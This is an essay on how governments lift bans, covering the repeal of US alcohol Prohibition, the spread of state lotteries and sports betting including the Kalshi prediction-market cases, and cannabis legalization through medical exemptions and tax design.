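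Boudreaux and Pritchard argue that Congress did not repeal Prohibition simply because it was unworkable, as is usually said. Unworkable laws can stay on the books for a very long time. When they were writing, several states still had adultery laws that nobody enforced or bothered to repeal. If voters had only wanted to drink in peace, Congress could have stopped paying for enforcement. But it could not openly tax a trade that the Constitution prohibited, so it needed repeal to raise money from alcohol.

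This is a clever argument, but the comparison with adultery is weak because adultery laws did not create a violent illegal industry. If Congress had stopped funding enforcement, bootleggers would still have had no courts to settle their disputes and no reason to stop bribing the police.

The first half of the theory, that the new income tax helped bring about the ban, is the weaker half. Wartime appeals to save grain and hostility to German-American brewers came in the same months as the tax, so the timing cannot show which of them mattered. Twenty-six states had also banned alcohol before the United States entered the war, although the federal income tax did not replace their lost revenue. State legislatures then ratified the amendment, even though the income tax went to the federal government rather than to the states.

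The second half holds up better. It explains why repeal came in 1933, after a decade in which hardly anyone in politics thought it possible. It is less convincing on why so many people wanted repeal, and Boudreaux and Pritchard accept that the shift in public feeling helped bring it about.

The new liquor taxes also did less than their promoters had promised. Congress had already raised income-tax rates in 1932, and total receipts were rising again in 1933, before the liquor taxes had brought in much. Levine and Reinarman point out that the Depression quickly absorbed the new revenue. Still, the hope of revenue had been enough to persuade legislators.

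### Learning from crime

García-Jimeno's explanation is that people learned how much crime enforcement caused. In the model, communities choose how strictly to enforce the ban based on their moral views about drinking and how much crime they expect enforcement to cause. At first they underestimate this crime. When strict enforcement makes the illegal trade more violent, they revise their expectations and ease off, and the alcohol market grows back.

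Estimates from city records of policing, crime and alcohol laws indicate that enforcement raised the homicide rate by 15 percent, and that the alcohol market recovered to 60 percent of its earlier size as cities relaxed enforcement. Cities could not police the murders and ignore the drinking, because the illegal trade was itself a major source of violence. So the cities with the most drinkers, which had limited police spending at first, were the slowest to cut it later.

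The voting evidence fits this fairly well. In about 1,700 counties that held liquor referendums both before and late in Prohibition, the anti-Prohibition share of the vote rose by an average of about 13 points. It rose most in places with many Catholics, Lutherans, Jews, immigrants and younger adults, the groups that García-Jimeno expected to be friendliest to alcohol. Homicide had also increased most in these places. After repeal, murders in the cities that reported to the FBI fell from an average of 8.6 per 100,000 people in 1930–1933 to 6.5 in 1934–1936.

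The crime figures are uncertain. In the simpler comparisons in García-Jimeno's supplement, the average city's homicide rate is not clearly higher in any single year of Prohibition. The increase appears only in cities with many likely drinkers, and the 15 percent figure depends on the model. The theory, which describes gradual learning, can explain why cities lost interest in enforcement during the 1920s but not why Congress acted in one particular winter.

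García-Jimeno also tested the revenue explanation, using the budgets of more than 120 cities. If fiscal pressure turned people against Prohibition, cities with the worst finances in 1928 or 1931 should have voted more heavily for repeal. Any differences were too small to distinguish from chance. This counts against the idea that voters in struggling cities wanted liquor taxes to rescue the local budget. It has little bearing on Boudreaux and Pritchard's claim about Congress and the federal budget, because every city faced the same federal shortfall and comparing cities cannot detect its effect.

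### Who campaigned for repeal

Opposition was small and scattered until 1926, when the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment, led by Pierre du Pont and other heads of large companies, took over the campaign. Many big employers had once supported the ban, hoping for a more sober and productive workforce. By the early 1930s, Levine and Reinarman write, the rich were more worried that mass disobedience of one law was weakening respect for all laws, including those that protected property. There were food riots in many cities. A commission appointed by President Hoover reported in 1931 that workers resented being kept from drink by employers who drank, and that the poor risked poisoning while the wealthy could usually get pure liquor. Senators heard that beer would have a "decidedly soothing tendency" on working men.

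Business leaders had a financial motive too. The du Ponts, along with some union leaders, hoped that liquor taxes would reduce income taxes. Effective income tax rates did fall from 1934 for people with incomes of $20,000 or less, who made up most taxpayers, but not for the very rich.

Women's groups had been prominent in the campaign for Prohibition, so their opposition to it was valuable. Pauline Sabin, who had been connected with the temperance movement, led the Women's Organization for National Prohibition Reform. According to the Connecticut Digital Newspaper Project's *Prohibition in the United States*, her background made it easier for other former supporters to question the ban without giving up their moral objections to drink.

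It's hard to say how much the campaigners contributed to repeal. Levine and Reinarman believe that it would have come eventually and that the association only hastened it. The same can be argued of the Depression.

### How Congress voted

The political scientists Ley and Clayton argue that most accounts of the Eighteenth and Twenty-first Amendments focus on temperance campaigners and interest groups and neglect the parties. House roll calls support this criticism. In 1917, 69 percent of voting Democrats and 69 percent of voting Republicans backed the Eighteenth Amendment. In February 1933, 85 percent of voting Democrats backed repeal, compared with 55 percent of voting Republicans.

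Repeal still needed Republican votes. A constitutional amendment requires two-thirds of each chamber, and the 179 Democrats in favor fell well short of that in a House where 409 members voted. The members who passed it had won their seats before Franklin Roosevelt's landslide of November 1932, and his new majority did not take office until March. The old Congress took the election result as a warning and a mandate for repeal. Levine and Reinarman give the parties less credit, noting that the Democratic candidate Al Smith ran against Prohibition in 1928 with little help from his party, and that most of the ideas and energy came from outside it.

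Beer was legalized first. Nine days into his presidency, Roosevelt asked Congress to amend the Volstead Act to allow it. Because the Constitution banned only "intoxicating" liquor, Congress could permit beer through an ordinary law declaring it not intoxicating. The House voted 316 to 97, and the Senate eventually 43 to 36, for a limit of 3.2 percent alcohol by weight, or about 4 percent by volume, the strength of a typical American lager before Prohibition. Several senators thought the change unconstitutional, and Senator Kean of New Jersey replied with the story of a Newark man who drank 29 glasses a day, was never drunk and lived to be nearly 90.

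Poelmans and colleagues tested whether the votes could be predicted by members' party and ideology, Roosevelt's share of the vote in each state, the state's brewing industry, its barley and hop crops, and how badly the Depression had hit its factories. Party and special interests mattered most. Members' ideology and economic hardship in their states had no clear effect. If anything, strong growth in a state's Democratic vote between 1928 and 1932 made its senators less likely to support beer.

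The hardship result has the same limit as the test on city budgets, because a federal beer tax would help the federal government wherever the beer was brewed. The result for brewers is more informative. Unlike most banned trades, brewing still had lawful businesses that could lobby openly. Many breweries had survived by making non-alcoholic beer, and others were ready to reopen. One congressman told the House that New England had 16 breweries ready to start and 59 more preparing. Growers also had a stake, and barley prices nearly doubled in the month after the bill passed.

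### What replaced the ban

Brewers had to pay the federal government $1,000 a year for a license and a tax of $5 a barrel, or roughly a penny on a ten-cent glass. States and cities could add their own charges. Beer became legal on April 7, 1933, in 21 of the 48 states, and 22 more had allowed it by the time national Prohibition ended in December. Kansas did not allow it until 1937. In the Mackinac Center's *Jason Taylor on the Social Changes That Led to Prohibition*, Taylor, who worked on the study of the beer vote, estimates that legal beer created about 100,000 jobs between April and July.

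Repeal of the Eighteenth Amendment took less than ten months. It is the only time one amendment has directly reversed another (Schaller, 1998, *Democracy at Rest*). State legislatures had ratified the Eighteenth Amendment, but Congress sent its repeal to specially elected state conventions, the other route the Constitution permits. More than forty legislatures were in session in early 1933, and lawyers working for repeal had already drafted bills to set up the conventions. On December 5, Utah became the thirty-sixth state to ratify the Twenty-first Amendment, which returned control of alcohol to the states.

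The states then had to design a system quickly. The main plan came from *Toward Liquor Control*, a study by Raymond Fosdick and Albert Scott published in October 1933. John D. Rockefeller Jr., a former supporter of the ban whom Fosdick advised, paid for the study. Levine and Reinarman describe it in detail. Fosdick and Scott preferred a public monopoly, in which a state authority would run its own shops and sell everything stronger than 3.2 percent in closed packages to take away. They argued that private sellers would always want to sell more, and would spend some of their profits on political influence and lax enforcement. In his foreword, Rockefeller called any approach that left the profit motive in place mere tinkering.

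States that did not want to run shops could license private ones. Fosdick and Scott recommended that each state have a single nonpartisan board to decide who could sell alcohol, where and at what hours. They also wanted to forbid "tied houses", meaning bars that a brewer or distiller owned or controlled by exclusive contract. Under either plan, prices had to stay low enough that drinkers would not go back to bootleggers.

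A model law based on the study reached legislators in January 1934. One of its drafters later estimated that fifteen states adopted the monopoly version almost word for word and that many more used the licensing version as a starting point. Within two years of repeal, nearly every state had an agency in charge of alcohol.

### Drinking and the illegal trade after repeal

Miron and Zwiebel estimate that alcohol consumption was virtually the same just after repeal as in the last years of Prohibition, and that it returned to about its pre-Prohibition level over the next decade. Levine and Reinarman put the full return much later, around 1970. The two accounts differ less than these dates suggest, because Levine and Reinarman's figures for 1945 are already about five-sixths of the 1915 level. The choice of drink changed sooner. By 1935 Americans were getting as much alcohol from beer as from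 spirits, and by 1945 they were getting about 50 percent more from beer.

Levine and Reinarman conclude that regulation held drinking down almost as well as Prohibition had, at least until 1960, though they acknowledge that the Depression and the Second World War also held it down. Britain never had a ban. Its government restricted supply and cut opening hours during the First World War, then kept the shorter hours and raised taxes further. Cirrhosis deaths there fell from 10 per 100,000 in 1914 to 5 in 1920 and 2 in the 1940s, according to an essay on drug policy in *American Heritage*. This weakens the argument that only a ban could have produced the American decline, though it does not prove that the United States could have had the same result as Britain.

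The illegal trade shrank greatly after repeal. Levine and Reinarman point out that the liquor business had probably been the freest large industry in the country under Prohibition, since speakeasies could set their own hours and sell anything to anyone, tax-free. Licensed bars had to close on time, follow detailed rules about food, music and bar stools, and pay taxes. Most complied because the license was profitable and the state could revoke it. By the end of the 1930s, four companies made about four-fifths of the country's distilled liquor. Regulators found a few large firms easier to deal with than thousands of small ones, but the firms' size also gave them the means to resist later public-health rules.

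Local bans survived within this system. As late as 1973, 545 of the country's 3,073 counties still prohibited all sales of spirits.

### Finland and Canada

Finland banned alcohol in 1919 and repealed the ban in 1932, a year before the United States and for many of the same reasons. It gave the production and sale of spirits to a state monopoly, while the American states that chose a monopoly took over only sales. Several Canadian provinces had replaced bans with government stores earlier, including Quebec and British Columbia in 1921 and Ontario in 1927. Fosdick and Scott could therefore point to working examples when they recommended state stores to American legislators. Levine and Reinarman think the Finnish system has held up best as health policy. Because the state owns production, the alcohol industry there has had less political power than its American counterpart, and the Finns have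 found it easier to add measures against heavy drinking.

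## Competition between neighboring states: lotteries and sports betting

Before national Prohibition, a state's ban on alcohol worked better when the neighboring states were dry too. When a neighboring state legalizes a product, people can drive there to buy it, so their own state's ban prevents fewer sales and the neighbor collects the revenue from those purchases.

Virginia started a lottery in 1988, and by 2004 North Carolina's other neighbors, Georgia, South Carolina and Tennessee, had lotteries too. *The Geography, Economics, and Politics of Lottery Adoption* (Coughlin, Garrett and Hernández-Murillo, 2006) cites an estimate that North Carolinians were spending $100 million a year on Virginia's lottery alone. In 2004 American states kept about 29 cents of each dollar of ticket sales after prizes, commissions and administration. At that rate Virginia was making roughly $29 million a year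 from North Carolina's residents. North Carolina's ban presumably still stopped some gambling, since many casual players won't drive an hour for a ticket. But legislators could estimate the money leaving the state more easily than the amount of gambling the ban prevented. North Carolina opened its own lottery in March 2006.

### From New Hampshire to 42 states

Private lotteries flourished in the nineteenth century. Many operated by mail, and several were corrupt. Congress banned interstate lottery business in the early 1890s, and by 1894 no state allowed a lottery of any kind. This remained true for almost 70 years.

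New Hampshire broke the ban in 1964, after 76 percent of voters in a referendum approved a state lottery. The state had neither an income tax nor a general sales tax, and it already raised more than half of its revenue by taxing particular goods. Its lottery was dull, with two drawings a year tied to the results of horse races. New York followed in 1967, with only moderate success. According to Lutter (2011), in *The Adoption of Lotteries in the United States, 1964–2007*, neither state had to do much to make its lottery attractive, because players had no alternative. New Jersey then offered a better product in the early 1970s, with monthly and later weekly drawings, and New Hampshire and New York lost revenue.

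Thirteen states had lotteries by 1975, 36 by the mid-1990s, and 42 by 2006. Lotteries began in the Northeast, spread to the Great Lakes and the West, and came to most of the South last. Every one was a state monopoly, perhaps because a state earns more that way than it could by taxing the profits of competing private firms.

By 2025 only five states had no lottery. Alaska and Hawaii border no other state. Nevada's casino industry did not want the competition. Utah and Alabama have large religious populations opposed to gambling, and they have kept their bans although all of Alabama's neighbors and all but one of Utah's sell lottery tickets. So pressure from neighbors makes a ban harder to keep, but a state can keep one if enough of its voters care about it.

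### Measuring the effect of neighbors

The spread of lotteries outward from New Hampshire is weak evidence that states influence each other. Neighboring states tend to have similar incomes, religions and budget problems, so they might legalize at about the same time without influencing each other. Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, tried to separate the two explanations with event history analysis, which is also used to study the timing of deaths, bankruptcies and job changes.

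The method follows each state through time and estimates how likely it is to adopt a lottery in a given year if it has not already done so. States without a lottery form the "risk set" and leave it when they adopt one. Researchers can therefore relate each state's decision to conditions in the year it was made. Older studies often compared states at a single date, which could mean explaining a 1985 lottery by the state's income in 1964.

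Berry and Berry covered the 48 contiguous states from 1964 to 1986. Each state supplied one observation for every year in which it could still adopt, giving about 900 observations, of which only 3 percent were adoptions. Their model turns a state's circumstances into a score:

score = −4.62 + 0.79E + 0.56M + 0.023I − 1.82F − 0.035R + 0.25N

E is 1 in the year of an election for governor and 0 otherwise. M is 1 in years that are neither an election year nor the year after one. I is real income per person, in hundreds of 1982 dollars. F is the state's budget balance as a share of its spending, so it is negative when the state runs a deficit. R is the percentage of residents who belong to fundamentalist churches, and N is the number of bordering states that already have a lottery. The probability that the state adopts a lottery that year is the share of a standard bell curve below the score.

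In an election year, a state with average income (89.5), average finances (a deficit of 9 percent), an average fundamentalist share (17.6 percent) and two neighbors with lotteries has a score of about −1.72. This corresponds to a 4.2 percent probability of adopting a lottery. The table varies the number of neighbors with lotteries and keeps income and religion at their averages. Berry and Berry report the yearly probabilities. The last column combines them over a governor's four-year term, using the same coefficients and average finances.

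| Neighbors with a lottery | Year after an election | Election year | Election year, poor finances | Whole four-year term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 2.1% | 3% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 4.2% | 6.3% | 10% |
| 4 | 2.2% | 11.0% | 15.2% | 25% |
| 6 | 6.5% | 23.4% | 30.0% | 51% |

An average state would probably go decades without adopting a lottery if none of its neighbors had one, but it would have an even chance of adopting one within a single term if six did.

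Income and religion mattered about as much. In an election year with average finances, a state with the lowest income in the sample had a 0.2 percent chance of adopting a lottery, against 24.9 percent for one with the highest. The chance was 1 percent for a state with the largest fundamentalist share of the population and 12.5 percent for one with the smallest, excluding Utah, where the share was far higher than anywhere else. Election timing also mattered, which makes sense because lotteries are popular and politicians would like voters to remember them. States were less likely to adopt a lottery when one party controlled the governorship and both houses of the legislature, the opposite of what Berry and Berry expected. They suggested that united governments can pass an actual tax increase, while divided ones settle for a lottery.

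The result for state finances is much weaker. Moving from very good finances to very poor ones raised the probability of adoption in an election year only from 2.7 to 6.3 percent, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. Berry and Berry still counted it as support for their theory.

They also emphasized the finding that neighbors matter most when a state is short of money and near an election. This is not evidence that the pressures reinforce each other, because the model has no term for such an interaction. The model uses a bell curve to convert a score into a probability. The curve is thin at its edge, so a change in the score has little effect when the probability is close to zero and more effect when it is higher. The pattern in the table would have appeared whether or not the pressures interact.

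Berry and Berry also wrongly date Connecticut's lottery to 1982. It opened in February 1972, according to Coughlin and colleagues. The model therefore treats a rich state with several neighbors that had lotteries as refusing one for a decade in which it was running one. The error affects only one state, so it is unlikely to change the results much, but it probably makes the effect of neighbors look smaller than it was.

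### Losing customers or learning from others

Legislators may copy a neighboring state's lottery because they fear losing sales across the border, or because they saw it raise money without much scandal and decided it was safe. Berry and Baybeck (2005), in *Using Geographic Information Systems to Study Interstate Competition*, concluded that lotteries spread through competition and not through learning. They used mapping software to measure how many residents live close to the border. That number matters to legislators worried about lost sales, but not to those learning from a neighbor's results.

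Sales figures show that players cross state borders to buy lottery tickets. Knight and Schiff's *Spatial Competition and Cross-border Shopping* (2012) used the jackpots of Powerball and Mega Millions, two games that many states sell jointly. When nobody wins a jackpot, it rolls over into the next drawing, which makes tickets better value in the states that sell that game without changing anything else about those states. Sales responded most in small states with many people living near the border, as one would expect if players were crossing it.

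Lutter is more doubtful about how much money was at stake, and suggests that legislators may have acted on an exaggerated estimate of what they were losing. Such an error would make little difference to whether a ban survives, since a legislature can act on a bad estimate as easily as on a good one, but it matters more for whether the legislature was wise to lift the ban.

Competition can also discourage legalization. *Dynamics of Policy Adoption with State Dependence* models cases in which the first jurisdiction to legalize makes legalization elsewhere less likely. One possible reason is that part of the appeal of going first is money from neighboring states' residents, and a state that legalizes after all its neighbors can only win back its own residents.

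### What later studies confirmed

Coughlin and colleagues reviewed the studies published up to 2004. Most found that a state was more likely to adopt a lottery if its neighbors had one, whether researchers counted adjacent lottery states or measured the share of the border they occupied. Two studies found no clear effect, but both had recorded only whether a state had any lottery neighbor, not how many it had or how much of the border they occupied. Higher income consistently made adoption more likely, and religious opposition made it less likely in nearly every study that measured fundamentalist or Southern Baptist membership.

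Researchers disagree about why income matters. Berry and Berry assumed that a lottery in a poor state would not sell enough tickets. But a 1999 report to a national commission found that people in households earning under $10,000 spent $597 a year on lotteries, compared with $196 in households earning over $100,000. Another explanation is that richer voters like lotteries because poorer people pay for them.

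The evidence on election timing became more mixed when a 2004 study did not find the pattern that Berry and Berry had found. Evidence that budget trouble leads states to adopt lotteries remained weak, as studies of deficits, debt, tax levels and federal grants found no consistent effect. One reason may be that lotteries do little to close a deficit. By 2002 they supplied only about 1.2 percent of state revenue. Fink, Marco and Rork, whom Coughlin and colleagues cite, found that total state tax revenue fell as lottery sales rose, partly because people bought fewer goods subject to sales tax.

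Lutter's study, which covers all 50 states up to 2007, may explain some of this disagreement. He divided the period into phases and found that deficits mattered for the first states to adopt lotteries, up to about 1974, and then lost their influence. A liberal state government also made adoption more likely at first, but that effect faded after about fifteen years. Lutter concludes that lotteries had by then become normal, so a state no longer needed a crisis or a particular party in power to adopt one. He also found that pressure from neighbors was stronger where the state government's politics already favored a lottery. Neighbors and moral attitudes both mattered over the whole period.

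Financial need explains why the first few states adopted lotteries better than it explains why later states did. Even a state in good financial health could dislike its residents' ticket purchases helping to fund a neighbor's schools. In the repeal of Prohibition, by contrast, the hope of revenue was important at the end.

### A court ends the federal ban on sports betting

Sports betting could not spread in the same way because Congress forbade states to license or authorize it in the Professional and Amateur Sports Protection Act of 1992 (PASPA). The act allowed sports leagues to sue any state that tried, but it did not make betting on sports a federal crime. Nevada kept its legal sportsbooks, and Delaware, Montana and Oregon kept the more limited games they had run before. Californians could drive to Nevada to bet, but California could not legally open its own sportsbooks in response.

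New Jersey wanted to legalize sports betting to help its Atlantic City casinos, four of which closed in 2014. Voters approved sports betting in 2011 and the legislature passed a law in 2012, but sports leagues sued and won. The state tried again in 2014 by repealing some of its prohibitions without issuing licenses, and lost again in the lower courts.

In May 2018 the Supreme Court ruled for New Jersey in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association*. The majority held that the Constitution lets Congress regulate people and businesses directly but not give orders to state legislatures, and that requiring a state to keep its ban on sports betting was such an order. Congress could still ban sports betting directly but has not done so.

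The Supreme Court ended PASPA's ban, and no legislature voted to repeal it. The justices did not weigh tax revenue, crime or the harm that gambling does. They struck down PASPA because of how Congress had written it. If Congress had banned sports betting directly, the ban might still be in force. The decision did not itself legalize sports betting. State bans remained until state legislatures or voters changed them, and those changes allowed competition between neighboring states to begin.

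Delaware and New Jersey took their first legal bets under the new rules in June 2018. Thirty-eight states had legal sports betting by 2024, and about 40 do now. Lotteries took four decades to spread that far. New Yorkers crossed into New Jersey to bet on their phones for more than three years before New York opened its own online market in January 2022. But competition between neighbors was only part of the reason sports betting spread so quickly. Companies such as DraftKings and FanDuel lobbied and advertised across the country, and most legislatures had already accepted a lottery. California and Texas, the two most populous states, have still not legalized sports betting. California voters rejected two rival measures in 2022, after tribal casinos and online betting companies spent heavily against each other.

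### Tax rates and harm

States tax what a sportsbook keeps after paying winners, usually about a tenth of the money bet. Nevada charges 6.75 percent of that, Pennsylvania 36 percent and New York 51 percent on online bets. If customers bet $100 and the company keeps $10, Nevada gets about 68 cents, Pennsylvania $3.60 and New York $5.10. Most states started with rates between about 7 and 20 percent.

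Several states have since raised their taxes on sports betting. Ohio doubled its rate from 10 to 20 percent in 2023, six months after betting began, and Illinois replaced its flat 15 percent rate with a scale from 20 to 40 percent in 2024. New Jersey raised its rate for online betting from 13 to 19.75 percent in 2025. A company that has already paid to attract customers is less likely to leave over a higher tax, which may be why legislatures felt able to raise rates.

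Yeola, Allen and colleagues (2025) report in *Growing Health Concern Regarding Gambling Addiction in the Age of Sportsbooks* that legal sports wagers grew from $4.9 billion in 2017 to $121.1 billion in 2023, when people placed 94 percent of them online. They also found that internet searches for help with gambling addiction were 23 percent higher after the *Murphy* decision than earlier trends would have predicted. Not everyone who searches for help is addicted, and helpline advertisements might have prompted some of the searches. The increase was larger after online sportsbooks opened than after physical ones did, which is consistent with the idea that easy access is the problem.

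Because states legalized sports betting at different times, researchers can compare changes in household finances in states that had legalized it with changes in states that had not yet done so. *Gambling Away Stability* (Baker and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison using records of household transactions. It found that the money bet on sports came out of savings and investments rather than other gambling or spending. Households already short of money took on more credit card debt and overdrew their accounts more often. *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling* (Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio, 2024) found that average credit scores fell by only about 0.3 percent, but that bankruptcies rose by more than a quarter some years after a state allowed online betting.

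Most people do not bet on sports, so a small average fall can hide severe losses among bettors. The bankruptcy estimate warrants the most caution because many states legalized betting just before or during the pandemic, when relief payments and pauses on debt collection disrupted the usual pattern of bankruptcies. Even so, the studies find effects in the same direction. Concern about similar losses led India to ban online money games in 2025, while American states have mostly responded with higher taxes.

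### A federal license against state bans

Since January 2025, states have faced competition in sports betting from Kalshi as well as from other states. Kalshi, a New York company, runs a prediction market, an exchange where people trade contracts on future events. A contract might pay $1 if a team wins and nothing if it loses, so a price of 60 cents implies roughly a 60 percent chance of winning. Under a license from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that oversees derivatives, Kalshi has offered sports contracts both in states that ban sports betting and in states that license it. It pays no state betting tax and accepts customers at 18, while most states require sportsbook customers to be 21.

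Kalshi argues that its contracts are "swaps", a type of derivative under federal law, and that state gambling laws therefore do not apply to them (Vladeck 2026, *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*). States reply that a contract on a football game is a bet, whatever the company calls it.

Federal appeals courts have split over Kalshi, with three ruling for the states and one for the company. The Third Circuit sided with Kalshi against New Jersey in April 2026. The Ninth Circuit ruled in August that sports contracts are gambling and that Nevada may regulate them (CBS News, *Court hands U.S. states a win*), and the Sixth Circuit has also ruled against the company. On November 17, the Fourth Circuit voted two to one not to stop Maryland from taking action against Kalshi for operating without a state license (Raymond, 2026, *Kalshi loses bid to prevent Maryland from policing prediction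 market*).

The CFTC has been rewriting the rules in ways that help Kalshi. If every contract on a sporting event were a swap, an ordinary bet at a Las Vegas casino might be one too, and the Sixth and Ninth Circuits both worried about the law reaching that far. In October the agency removed state-licensed sportsbooks from the definition of a swap, with immediate effect, and proposed adding event contracts to it (Tupikova 2026, *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*). That proposal is not yet final.

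On December 4 the agency also approved a final rule on contracts that involve gaming, war, terrorism and certain other subjects (Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026)). According to the law firm Cahill, the 2011 rule had banned such contracts outright, without the public-interest test that the statute calls for. The new rule sets out how the agency will apply that test and takes effect 60 days after publication (CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026)). It thus replaces a federal ban with case-by-case review, without a new law from Congress.

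The Supreme Court has not yet decided whether to hear New Jersey's appeal. Thirty-nine states, the District of Columbia and the National Football League have asked it to do so (Tupikova, 2026, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*). Most of those states license sports betting themselves, so they are protecting their own licenses and taxes more than opposing gambling. On December 7 Kalshi asked the Court to wait, and to send the Sixth and Ninth Circuit cases back for reconsideration under the new federal rules (Gouker, 2026, *Kalshi Doesn’t Want SCOTUS To Take Case Yet, But Nevada Does*). Nevada wants a ruling now, although it won its case.

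For now, states can still enforce their bans where courts allow it. Utah, which has neither a lottery nor legal sports betting, charged Kalshi and its two founders with felonies in late October, a day after the CFTC sued to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against the company. Utah dropped the charges after Kalshi withdrew its sports contracts and some others from the state. Utah can't prosecute the Idaho shops that sell lottery tickets to its residents, but a state can prosecute an online seller that does business within its borders, unless federal law prevents it.

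If the Supreme Court eventually sides with Kalshi, Utah will lose that power, and states with licensed sportsbooks will face federally licensed competitors that pay them nothing. New York could hardly keep collecting 51 percent from its sportsbooks while such a competitor offered the same customers nearly the same bet.

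## Exemptions that grow into an industry: cannabis

The first federal law against cannabis, the Marihuana Tax Act of 1937, required anyone acquiring the drug to obtain a government order form and pay a tax on each ounce. Doctors, researchers, manufacturers and others who had registered with the tax authorities paid $1. Everyone else owed $100, which is more than $2,000 in today's money.

In principle, anybody could buy cannabis this way. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Leary v. United States* (1969), reproduced on FindLaw, the Treasury had modeled the bill on an earlier narcotics law that let only registered people buy. Its lawyer testified that the department dropped that restriction because of constitutional doubts and instead put a heavy tax on unregistered buyers, as Congress had done with machine guns. The House committee expected the $100 rate to keep the drug from people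 who wanted it for "illicit uses".

The paperwork also deterred buyers. The form recorded the names of the buyer and the seller, the Internal Revenue Service kept a copy, and state and local police could ask to see it. By 1965 possession was apparently a crime in every state, so an unregistered buyer who paid the tax would have been giving prosecutors written evidence. Timothy Leary, a psychologist and campaigner for psychedelic drugs, had not paid it on the half ounce that customs officers found in his car. According to the Supreme Court transcript *Timothy F. Leary vs. United States of America* (1968), when a justice asked whether anybody had ever paid the $100, Leary's lawyer said nobody had. The government conceded that no unregistered buyer seemed even to have tried.

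The courts nevertheless treated the levy as a tax. In *United States v. Sanchez* (1950), also on FindLaw, the Supreme Court upheld the $100 rate even though it was meant to regulate. In Leary's case, the government argued that its officials would never have sold him the form, so he had risked nothing by not asking. In effect, it was arguing that the tax was a ban. The justices replied that Congress had chosen to tax these sales rather than forbid them, and they reversed Leary's conviction because compliance would have forced him to incriminate himself. A year later, Congress banned cannabis openly through the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, which put it in Schedule I, the category for drugs with no accepted medical use.

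### From patients to shops

In November 1996 California voters approved Proposition 215 with about 56 percent in favor. It let patients or their caregivers possess and grow cannabis on a doctor's recommendation. It covered cancer, AIDS and other listed conditions, plus any other illness for which cannabis gives relief. Prohibition had a similarly loose exemption for medicinal whiskey. Proposition 215 also included a request that the authorities work out a way to distribute cannabis, but it licensed no shops.

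A few underground dispensaries in San Francisco had supplied people with AIDS since the late 1980s. Within weeks of the vote, dozens of "compassion clubs" were open. *Regulating compassion*, an account of Canada's medical cannabis policy, counted more than 250 dispensaries in California, supplying over 200,000 patients. A few years later, *It can't hurt to ask* put the figures at more than 1,000 dispensaries and 250,000 patients. These rough estimates imply that the average number of patients per dispensary fell from about 800 to about 250. This competition gave dispensaries good reason to want customers who were not ill.

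Federal law still banned all of this, and in 2005 the Supreme Court confirmed that Congress could prohibit even cannabis that patients grew at home under state law. But in October 2009 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to concentrate on patients and suppliers who clearly complied with state medical laws, and since December 2014 Congress has barred the department from spending money to stop states from carrying out those laws.

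Colorado's register of medical patients grew from about 5,000 people at the start of 2009 to more than 100,000 two years later. The federal memo was one cause, and another was the state health board's refusal in July 2009 to limit how many patients one supplier could serve. In 2010 Colorado began licensing the shops. Their owners now had permits worth protecting, and the state had an agency whose work depended on those permits. Third Way's *America's Marijuana Evolution* counts 13 states with medical marijuana laws when Barack Obama took office in 2009 and 28 when Donald Trump did in 2017.

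Voters in Colorado and Washington legalized sales to all adults in November 2012. Beau Kilmer, a drug-policy researcher at RAND, said in MPR News' *Looking ahead to U.S. marijuana legalization* (2012) that no modern jurisdiction had lifted its ban on commercial production for non-medical use before. Colorado's shops opened on January 1, 2014. For the first months, only existing medical businesses could hold the new licenses, so owners who had started under the medical exemption got a head start in the larger market.

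The medical exemption probably helped bring about full legalization more by making it look less risky than by creating an industry that lobbied for it. Voters had lived near dispensaries for years, and officials had licensing rules they could adapt. National reform groups paid for much of the Colorado campaign, and some medical suppliers in Washington opposed the 2012 initiative. When Californians first voted on adult sales in 2010, the three northern counties best known for growing cannabis were among those that rejected the measure. Sellers who profit from an exemption may fear the taxes and competitors that come with full legalization.

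As of March 2025, 39 states allowed medical use of cannabis and 24 allowed adult use, according to *Influence of Socio-Ecological and Economic Correlates on Marijuana Legalization Policy*. All 24 had a medical law first. The other 15 still allowed only medical use, some more than a decade after legalizing it, so the medical exemption made legalizing adult use easier but did not guarantee it.

Canada followed a similar path, except that judges started it. In 2000 an Ontario appeal court ruled that the ban was unconstitutional without an exemption for the sick, and the federal government introduced rules for medical use the next year. From 2014 it relied on commercial growers, and more than 100 companies had licenses when recreational sales to adults began on October 17, 2018. By then the industry had powerful backers. Constellation Brands, which sells Corona beer in the United States, had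 agreed that summer to invest about C$5 billion in the grower Canopy Growth. Julian Fantino, a former Toronto police chief who had opposed legalization as a member of Parliament, was running a medical cannabis company.

A country can legalize cannabis without a medical industry coming first. Uruguay had none when its legislature legalized supply in December 2013, at the urging of President José Mujica, who wanted to take the trade away from traffickers. Most Uruguayans opposed legalization in polls.

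### Taxes, caps, public shops and clubs

A legislature lifting a ban on cannabis has to decide who may sell it, which products they may sell and how to tax them. Caulkins, Kilmer and colleagues (2015) argued in *Options and Issues Regarding Marijuana Legalization* that these choices determine how much of the illegal market disappears, how much problem use grows and how much money governments raise.

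A levy can depend on weight, price or potency. The table applies three states' 2024 rates to 3.5 grams (about an eighth of an ounce) of flower that costs $30 before tax and contains 20 percent THC.

| Basis of the levy | Starting point | Price falls to $15 | THC rises to 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (Alaska, $50 an ounce) | $6.25 | $6.25 | $6.25 |
| Price (Washington, 37 percent) | $11.10 | $5.55 | $11.10 |
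| Potency (Connecticut, 0.625 cents per milligram of THC) | $4.38 | $4.38 | $6.56 |

Prices have fallen steeply after legalization, and a levy on price falls with them, just when a government worried about heavy use would want it to rise. A levy on weight stays the same, but it favors stronger products and takes a larger share of the price as prices fall. Canada charges growers C$1 a gram or 10 percent of their price, whichever is greater. On flower that a grower sells for C$10 a gram, both come to C$1. If the price drops to C$3, the fixed charge takes a third of it. California also had a levy by weight, and abolished it in 2022 after wholesale prices collapsed.

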